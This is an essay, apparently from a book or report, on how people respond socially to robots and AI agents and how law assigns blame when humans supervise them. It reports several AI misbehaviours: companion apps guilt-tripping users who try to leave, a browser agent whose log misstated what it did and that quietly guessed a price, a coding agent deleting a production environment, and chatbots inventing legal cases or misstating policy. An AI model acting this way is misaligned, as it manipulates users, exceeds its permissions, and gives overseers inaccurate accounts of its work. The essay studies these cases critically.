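A user who discovers that her booking agent has been earning commissions for its deployer may feel betrayed as well as overcharged, whereas few people feel betrayed by a spreadsheet. Such feelings are an example of social valence, the third of Calo's three qualities. He thought robots had more of it than perhaps any earlier technology, partly because they are physically present, and a thing that moves around a room with apparent purpose looks alive. If the body matters that much, an agent that only produces text should affect people less.

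### The experiments behind social valence

Calo pointed out that very little is needed to set off the response. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and out of a rectangle, and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people, who chased and fought one another. The shapes had no faces and did not speak, so the students were responding only to movement.

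Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues tested something closer to a legal question in 2012. Forty students each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The students played a game for a $20 prize, and Robovie wrongly told them they had not done well enough to win. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. As a group, the students held it more accountable than a vending machine but less than a human. Kahn's team proposed that robots might belong to a new "ontological category", a kind of being that people regard as neither alive nor a mere object.

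The hidden operator let Robovie converse better than the robots of 2012 could on their own. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of Robovie's body from the effect of fluent conversation, which language models can now produce without a body.

Calo also cited Victoria Groom and colleagues at Stanford, who had people operate either a humanoid robot or one shaped like a car. By his account, the more human the robot looked, the more its operators shared both the blame for failure and the praise for success with it.

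Calo's most dramatic evidence was an anecdote from Iraq, where a soldier in a bomb-disposal team ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. American tort law often compensates people hurt while rescuing another person, but not those hurt while rescuing possessions or a pet. Calo asked whether that distinction would still be fair to people who form deep and predictable attachments to machines. This problem does depend on the machine having a body, since nobody can physically rescue a chatbot.

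Calo's article also cited evidence that did not involve a body. *The Media Equation* (1996), by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, described people who rated a computer's performance more kindly when they answered on that computer than on a different one, much as people are more polite to someone's face. The computer communicated through text on a screen. Calo noted that Reeves and Nass had found such effects even in people who knew the technology well, though he acknowledged that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thought the effects were overrated.

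### Speech and substitution

Balkin doubted that movement was the most important cue. He wrote that robots may seem alive because they move, but AI systems may seem alive because they speak, and people have associated humanity far more with speech than with movement. His example was *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. Calo had mentioned the same film in a footnote.

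Balkin also thought that "social valence" was not quite the right description, and proposed the term *substitution effect*. In his view, people let a robot stand in for a person or an animal in certain situations and for certain purposes, and otherwise treat it as an object. They seldom mistake it for a living thing. He compared this to margarine, which people use in place of butter without believing that it is butter.

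People sometimes put a machine in a person's place out of emotion, as when a soldier mourns a robot, and sometimes deliberately, as when a company replaces workers with machines that do not join unions or take breaks. In both cases the machine takes over only some of a person's roles, and people can withdraw the status they have given it whenever that suits them. A user might confide in an agent late at night and cancel the subscription the next morning to save $20 a month. The company that sells the agent might advertise it as a caring friend and later describe it in court as a text-prediction tool.

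Balkin observed that people would feel betrayed if a companion robot sent their personal data to a corporation, although nobody thinks a camera or a microphone can betray them. He added that anyone who deals with such a machine is dealing with the people who deployed it, often without realising it.

Calo's and Balkin's accounts therefore lead to different expectations about AI agents. If people respond mainly to a machine's presence and movement, their response should be much weaker when the machine only writes. If they respond mainly to language, good enough text should be sufficient to produce the response.

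### Four weeks with a chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled test that assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model encouraged a relationship by using a *steering vector*, a pattern of internal activity that they could add to the model to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The five versions ranged from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

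The model's writing style affected how people responded to it. On 100-point scales, people who talked to the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, and about 10 points higher on feeling understood, than people who talked to the colder versions. They also relied on the model slightly more and leaned more toward seeing it as a friend than as a tool. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the warmest version was less appealing.

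People also kept wanting the warm model after they began to enjoy it less. In the first session they found it 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth the gap shrank to 4 points. Sadness at parting rose over the same month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve their mental or social wellbeing.

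These effects are modest, and the trial compared warm text with cold text, not text with a robot. But it shows that a machine's words alone can increase attachment. The trial is also relevant to agents that aren't sold as companions, because a third of the participants had sought companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in the previous year, mostly from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking each year. People rated the warm versions as more likeable but no more helpful, so a developer could make an agent less ingratiating without making it less useful.

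Another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, gave 981 people a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both the mode and the type of conversation affected emotional dependence, and people who already trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it became more dependent. At first, people who spoke to the chatbot reported less loneliness and dependence than those who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

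Attachment does not necessarily change the rest of a person's life. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in their relationships or social health. People with a stronger desire for connection saw the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends.

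### Robots compared with chatbots

Direct comparisons give Calo more support, at least for short encounters. Jamy Li's *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots with characters on a screen. Robots in the same room tended to be more persuasive, and people judged them more favourably. But people responded to a robot shown on a screen in much the same way as to a virtual character. The advantage seems to come from sharing a room with the machine rather than from its robot shape.

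Most of those experiments used machines that could say very little. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave Pepper, a humanoid robot, and a chatbot on a laptop the same language model, GPT-4o. Sixty people read about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial trouble, and then discussed her with either the robot or the chatbot. The machine used an empathetic tone with half of them and a neutral tone with the other half. The participants then said how many hours they would volunteer to stuff envelopes for her fundraiser.

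Participants offered to volunteer an average of 3.4 hours after talking with the empathetic version of the robot and 4.0 hours after talking with the other version. For the chatbot, the averages were 4.6 and 3.0 hours, respectively. The differences were not statistically significant, and neither were those in likeability, trust or sense of social presence. But each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of an hour. The published statistics on volunteering also correspond to 30 people, not 60, which makes the result even less certain. And because the chatbot spoke aloud, the comparison provides little evidence about text alone.

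Adding a visible body can even make an agent less appealing. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice-only agent with one that appeared on screen as a human figure. On average, people rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 for the voice-only agent and 7.05 for the figure. The gap is small compared with the spread of individual ratings, but it gives no evidence that a visible body helps.

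Balkin's view has held up better for lasting attachment, since text can evidently produce it. Calo's view holds up for a machine in the same room as a person, because its physical presence makes it more persuasive. None of these experiments followed robot users and users of a text-only agent over the same few weeks, so they don't show which group would become more attached. They also concern conversation, whereas an agent that spends an hour sorting invoices in the background gives its user much less to respond to.

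### Cruelty to robots

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, presented one of the first legal proposals in this area at the 2012 We Robot conference. *Extending legal protection to social robots* (Darling, 2012) suggested that society might come to want laws against abusing robots, like those against abusing animals. Darling did not claim that robots could suffer.

Her first argument was that animal protection already follows human feelings more closely than biology. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and campaigns to save the whales attracted little support until the public heard recordings of whale song. People who grow attached to robots may demand similar protection for them. Her second argument concerned the abuser's character. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because the child might go on to kick a cat, and Kant made a comparable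 argument about adults who are cruel to animals.

Darling's evidence mostly involved robots with physical bodies. In one military test, a six-legged robot cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time, until the colonel in charge stopped the exercise as inhumane. Darling later asked people at a workshop to destroy toy robot dinosaurs. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* reports that after much agonizing, one man reluctantly struck a toy with a hatchet, and silence followed.

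She tentatively defined a social robot as "an embodied object" with some autonomous behaviour, designed to interact socially with humans. That definition excludes chatbots, and the comparison with animals also fits them less well. Cruelty laws restrain an owner who might hurt the animal, but a user attached to a chatbot has more to fear from the company, which can alter or withdraw it. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users in distress after outages and changes to their AI companions. A ban on cruelty would not help these users, who would need something like a right to advance notice or to continued access to the old version.

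The closest thing to Darling's proposal so far has come from a developer, Anthropic, which in August 2025 gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Anthropic did this because the models might have some welfare of their own, a possibility Darling's argument did not depend on.

### The android fallacy

Richards and Smart did not want the law to encourage people's feelings about robots. In the paper that opened the first We Robot, they warned against the *android fallacy*, the idea that robots are just like people and that the law should treat humanoid robots differently from others. They wrote that robots "are, and for many years will remain, tools", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*. They noticed that even engineers in laboratories talked about robots as if they were people, calling cameras "eyes" and saying that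 a robot was "scared" of obstacles.

They were worried partly about liability. In his review for Jotwell, Burkert explained that the more human a robot seems, the more readily people may credit it with free will, and the less responsibility its designers will bear. Kahn's students, for example, blamed Robovie for a mistake its operator had arranged.

Richards and Smart excluded bodiless software from their definition of a robot, but their warning applies especially well to language models. An agent that deletes a customer's files can immediately write a fluent apology, which encourages her to be angry at the agent. California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from shifting blame to its AI in court by pleading that the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't address the customer's own reaction, which may affect whether she thinks of suing anyone.

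Their objection does not rule out Darling's proposal, because a legislature could ban people from torturing robotic pets in public while holding the manufacturer fully liable for anything the pets do. But such a law might encourage people to think of the machines as victims, and therefore as responsible beings too.

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, went further and denied that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights. They argued that being human means living in a body and taking part in social practices. On this view, people act on the world through a robot, as a blind person does through a cane. They therefore also rejected the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's suggestion that robots should be slaves, arguing that only a being that people can dehumanise can be a slave.

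They thought the debate did harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI systems already hurt, through biased decisions, exploited labour and lost privacy. It also distracted from the responsibility of those who design and sell the systems. This claim is hard to test, since a scholar who stopped writing about robot rights would not necessarily start writing about labour.

Birhane and van Dijk have a stronger case against writers who base robot rights on future machine consciousness than against Darling, who relied on effects on humans. They partly agree with her about those effects. They discuss Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a man painful electric shocks. The man was an actor and was unharmed, but some participants were traumatised. Birhane and van Dijk concede that society may likewise have reasons to discourage simulated cruelty,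 even though the machine suffers no injustice. That would support a rule about human conduct without giving the robot any right.

### Robots that exploit trust

Woodrow Hartzog treated people's responses to machines as a weakness that sellers could exploit. His *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a broad federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, take the lead on consumer robots. Hartzog found Richards and Smart's definition of a robot too narrow for this purpose and included software without a body, because it can cheat people in similar ways.

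One of Hartzog's examples used only text. Programs on the dating app Tinder posed as flirtatious users, then tried to persuade their matches to download a game or hand over credit card details. Under the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A program that pretends to be a potential date plainly meets that test. He was less sure about the reverse case, in which a company lets people believe a robot is acting by itself while a human secretly controls it. Children in particular tell robots secrets they would keep from adults.

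Hartzog found emotional pressure the hardest problem. His family had a robot vacuum cleaner called Rocco, and he imagined a later model with a cute face, a voice and a stock of jokes. After years, it starts to splutter, looks up at him and says it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. He knows Rocco is a machine, so it is not obvious that anyone has deceived him. The FTC's power over *unfair* practices may fit better. The agency has used it against sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to free choice. One of its examples is a seller who takes an appliance apart for inspection and refuses to reassemble it until the customer signs a service contract. Hartzog thought attachment to a robot might be such an obstacle, especially for children and the elderly.

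Something like Rocco's plea now exists in text. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 user farewells to companion apps. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making users feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving.

Under Hartzog's approach, a regulator only has to ask what the company built and said, and how that affected the customer, which avoids the argument over what a machine is. Kaminski (2015), in *Who Regulates the Robots?*, praised his guide to the FTC's powers but thought it might be counterproductive to name one agency as the best, because robots would need many regulators. She also doubted that the FTC was well equipped to deal with devices that belong to other people. The same concern applies to someone whose private messages pass through a friend's AI agent, since she never bought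 anything from the company that runs it.

### Electronic persons

Calo expected the law to make room for a new kind of legal subject, "halfway between person and object", which he called *quasi res*. In criminal law, if a man throws a brick at one person and hits another, the law transfers his intent to the actual victim, but not if he was aiming at a wall. Calo suggested that intent might also transfer when a man aims at a humanoid robot and injures a bystander. A court could treat the robot like a person for that purpose and like an object in a dispute over agency law. Balkin's substitution effect describes the same sort of partial status, though he stressed how unstable it would be.

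The best-known attempt at a new status came in February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal was about compensation, so it was closer to Solum's insured trustee than to Calo's concern with human feelings.

Critics doubted that legal personhood for robots could be limited to compensation. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robots' Legal Personality* (2017) noted that a self-driving car that is liable for an accident might also need the power to own property and make contracts. Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected on broader grounds, which Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) sets out. They argued that the law should make something a person only if that serves the purposes of the legal system, which exists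 to serve people's interests. Personhood for robots probably would not, they argued, partly because companies could use robots to shield themselves from liability.

In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality, and the European Commission never proposed it. By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its position and recommended that any reform begin by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. *I, Robot?*, a 2024 book chapter, still used Richards and Smart's phrase in its subtitle and complained that fiction had distorted much of the debate.

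Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI in advance, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three statutes also cover things other than AI. Idaho's covers environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects, and Utah's includes plants, bodies of water and the weather.

The statutes leave more room for an intermediate category than they seem to. Idaho denies personhood to animals but still punishes cruelty to them. A state could likewise prohibit the abuse of social robots, as Darling suggested, without making any robot a person, though none of these three states has done so.

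### Laws for companion chatbots

Legislators have been much more active where the machine's user is at risk. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It regulates "companion chatbots", defined by their ability to give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition comes close to describing social valence in law, and it does not mention a body.

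Operators must tell users they are dealing with AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A similar New York law, which the state's attorney general enforces, took effect in November 2025.

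The research suggests that the reminders may not achieve much. They correct the belief that a chatbot is human, but as Balkin pointed out, people usually know what they are dealing with. Darling described owners of Sony's robotic dog AIBO who knew it was a machine and still felt guilty when they put it back in its box. The suicide procedure addresses a danger that remains even when users know they are talking to a machine.

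Newsom vetoed a stricter measure, Assembly Bill 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to banning them for minors. He had grounds for concern, because developers can foresee that a chatbot used by millions will sometimes fail.

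SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations or technical help, so a travel company's booking agent would probably be exempt. A general-purpose assistant is harder to exclude, because the same program can book a flight and discuss a divorce.

ChatGPT is such an assistant, and it is the subject of the largest government action in this area. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific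 protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

The central allegation is that a company misled consumers about its product. Hartzog had much this kind of case in mind, although he expected the FTC to lead. Public officials brought these suits on behalf of consumers, whereas in *Garcia* a bereaved mother had to bring the claim herself. None of the suits requires a court to decide whether ChatGPT is more than an object.

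Consumer and child protection rules have therefore taken the place of the third category that Calo predicted. He was right that people's social responses to machines would change the law, but the new rules impose duties on companies and protect users without changing the machine's legal status. They do less for an adult who was never deceived but whose companion the company discontinues. Calo asked how courts should compensate someone for the loss of a machine when no replacement on the market could restore the attachment. For a chatbot, the obvious measure of damages is still the value of the unused part of the subscription.

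## Who takes the blame when a person is supposed to supervise the agent?

The students in Kahn's study blamed a robot for what its hidden operator had done. In most of the accidents that Elish studied, reporters and officials instead focused blame on a human operator, and the automated system the operator was supposed to be watching largely escaped it. Elish's term for this outcome is "moral crumple zone". The term applies readily to AI agents, because companies often respond to worries about agents by promising that a person will approve the agents' actions.

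### How a moral crumple zone forms

A moral crumple zone usually begins when a company automates most of a job but keeps a person to watch the machine and take over in an emergency. She remains formally responsible, although the machine now controls nearly everything. Her display leaves out part of what the machine is doing, so when something goes wrong she has to guess. After an accident, people look for whoever was nearest and could have acted, and pay less attention to the managers and designers who set up the arrangement.

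At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the safety systems were meant to work with little human help. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and water drained out through it. The backup supply failed too, because a valve had stayed closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position.

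The operators also had no direct gauge of the cooling water level. They inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and kept the reactor running, and engineers had designed the control room without a gauge the operators needed.

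Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when control passes from a machine back to a person. In 2009, as the plane flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without that measurement, the autopilot disconnected, and the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the plane stopped working. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. At one point his colleague was trying to push it down, but neither control stick transmitted the other's movements, so neither man knew what the other was doing.

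The stall warning made matters worse. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators listed equipment, training and the crew's reactions among the causes. American news reports focused on the crew, and CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes on other planes. Elish adds that regulators had certified the autopilot as a separate piece of software, which had to give the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard it had worked correctly, so the crew was the only part of the system that could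 officially have failed. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated planes, so they had little practice flying by hand.

Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. She also describes accidents in which the operators did not become a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, caused at least six massive overdoses. The machine indicated that it had not delivered radiation when it had, so technicians repeated the dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction. The accidents also became public only after investigators had traced the fault, nearly two years after the first overdose.

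### Pilots and safety drivers

Before she published on crumple zones, Elish examined how American law treated the autopilot. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes a federal regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying a computer does. Courts have consistently upheld the regulation.

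In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The claimant blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not using his autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the claimant argued that the crew had turned the autopilot off by accident because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual warned of that danger, and the court treated the warning as a kind of guard. A pilot could therefore be at fault for choosing not to use the automation, and a manufacturer could avoid blame for an unguarded switch by warning about it in the manual.

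Claimants sometimes did better. When an autopilot malfunction injured a passenger in *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a California appeals court required the airline to prove it could not have prevented the fault. The aircraft maker Piper lost a case in which enough evidence survived to show the autopilot had malfunctioned. But a crash usually destroys such evidence, and lawyers in the field told Elish and Hwang that claimants very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers.

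Elish and Hwang concluded that driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis, because courts had handled earlier automation without one. They did not find this reassuring, because the operator had become what they called a "liability sponge", someone who takes on responsibility for actions spread across the whole system.

Taking the blame is different from paying. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, so an airline often pays for its pilots' mistakes, while the pilots lose their reputations and sometimes their lives. Elish's later article is explicitly more about public blame than legal liability, although she expected one to influence the other.

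Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, was blamed and prosecuted. She was at the wheel of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber's system disabled that feature whenever it was driving. Federal investigators found that Uber relied on the driver to brake in an emergency but had not designed the system to alert her. Within days of the crash, the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

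Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. If she completed probation, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour.

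*Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* (Riess and Sottile) reports that investigators found Vasquez had been watching television on her phone. This put her at fault in a way that the Air France pilots were not. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also listed Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes. Uber had put her alone in a car that drove itself nearly all the time and expected her to stay alert for hours. Elish's complaint still holds despite the evidence about the phone, because several people contributed to the death and only Vasquez has a criminal record for it.

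### Two minutes per approval

In 2015 Tesla proposed a feature that closely resembles the approval step in an AI agent. The car would decide when to change lanes, but the driver would have to approve each change with the turn signal. Elish cites the proposal as a case in which the human is "at once superfluous and essential".

Agents can ask for many more signatures than cars can. Suppose the heating company described earlier has its agent set aside unusual commands for one employee to approve. She receives 240 of them in an eight-hour day:

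480 minutes ÷ 240 = 2 minutes each

To check a command properly, she has to look at the weather forecast, the boiler's settings and the history of the house, which takes ten minutes:

240 × 10 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 hours

The company therefore needs five people for a job it has given to one. If she checks each command properly, she gets through 48 and leaves 192 households waiting. She can clear the queue only by leaving most of it unchecked. Her manager can criticise her either way, and if a pipe bursts, the record will show that she approved the command.

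Even without a quota, people pay less attention to what they approve as approvals accumulate, a problem that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that long use of automated systems weakens the skills and alertness needed to supervise them. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, some of them preliminary, but two developers share its main concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

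It also reports a more encouraging finding from Anthropic's data. Experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt agents more often. They may have learned to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step, which is a sensible way to use limited attention, but only works if users can see those signs.

### How well people check an agent's work

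In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's error isn't obvious. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained an error that the checks missed. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

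They readily dealt with the errors that made the checks fail, but missed 43 of 71 hidden ones, or about 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, so an employer cannot assume that somebody who uses agents every day is good at supervising them.

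Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference may be time spent fixing the error. But even the unsuccessful checks took almost three times as long as the heating company's employee has for each command.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks were not identical. But if one success is enough to make people less careful, a supervisor whose agent is right 99 times out of 100 will be less careful nearly all the time.

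An agent's own account of its work can also mislead the person checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with twelve employees of a technology company. One participant used the agent to order a pizza with side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket, but the basket contained only two. The operators at Three Mile Island made the same kind of mistake when they took the full tank as a sign that the reactor had enough water.

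Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of the users noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new display. People who accepted a wrong answer had often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable, so the new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, it suggests that a company cannot make supervision reliable merely by showing the supervisor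 a tidier summary.

### Signing for the machine's work

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement that recommended nonexistent books and credited them to real authors. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to help produce the 64-page insert for an outside company. He publicly admitted that he had not checked the results, and the company dropped him. kenradio's essay in *The Moral Crumple Zone* presents him as the person left to take the blame.

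That is only partly convincing. Buscaglia chose to use the tool, and he could have checked each title in a library catalogue in less than a minute. But the newspaper printed a supplement that none of its editors had reviewed, and the company that supplied it had evidently not checked the books either. Several organisations had removed or skipped their own checks, but the writer received most of the public criticism directed at individuals.

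Lawyers have a weaker excuse for missing an AI's mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it invented several. A colleague signed the court papers without reading the cases. Both men stood by the fake cases after the other side and the judge questioned them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, saying that lawyers could use AI but had a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. Courts in several countries have since dealt with hundreds of similar incidents. Blaming the lawyer is usually fair, because a lawyer can look up a case in a legal database, has a professional duty to do so and can refuse to sign. A junior associate whose firm demands forty filings a week could more reasonably blame the firm.

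An incident at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is a closer parallel to Elish's cases. The *Financial Times* reported the following February that a coding agent called Kiro had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of one of Amazon's services. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error" and said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

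Amazon was right to look for a human cause. An essay on AIhub makes the general point that when people talk of a machine's "decision" to delete a production environment, they hide the humans who set its permissions and authorised its use. But the label "user error" draws attention to the engineer, although the company was responsible for the permissions and the lack of a second check. Amazon later required a second person to review such access, which suggests that it also saw a fault in its controls.

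### When the company blames the machine

Some companies have tried the opposite defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline then refused the refund, because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

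An airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The customer could recover even though he had lost only money, because negligent misstatement is an exception to the economic loss rule.

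Air Canada also blamed the customer. The chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, and the airline said he should have followed the link. That argument would have made him responsible for checking the airline's own chatbot. The tribunal rejected it too, because he had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another.

An experiment suggests why blaming the machine can be tempting. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had students discuss by text message which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. Each student's partner secretly worked for the researchers and either cooperated or refused to agree. Half the students used an ordinary messaging app, and half used one that suggested replies written by AI. Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the result in percentages.

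When the conversation failed, students with the ordinary app gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average. Students with the AI app gave their partner 64% and trusted the partner more. Both groups gave themselves roughly the same share, so students assigned the AI blame that would otherwise have gone to their partner. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI no significant share of the credit.

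The partner had followed a script and used none of the app's suggestions, so he was equally responsible in both groups. But only the students with the AI app could blame an AI, and having that third option may itself have drawn some blame away from the partner. The analysis covered 98 conversations among students aged 18 to 25, and nobody lost anything when they failed. The result suggests that people will let software share the blame for a person's behaviour, at least when little is at stake.

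A company can therefore shift blame to the AI or to the person supervising it, and Balkin's warning about opportunism applies to both. California's AB 316 now bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously, so a company there has more reason to blame the person who approved what its agent did.

### Article 14 and rules set in advance

The European Union's AI Act includes rules meant to make the supervisor's job possible. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose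 supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties address several of the failures Elish described. They would rule out a control room without a water gauge, for example. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, so an employee who knows about automation bias may still have only two minutes for a decision that needs ten. The rules also cover only high-risk systems, which leaves out most agents that book hotels or tidy files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm. A company could comply with the wording of Article 14 and still leave its employees in that position.

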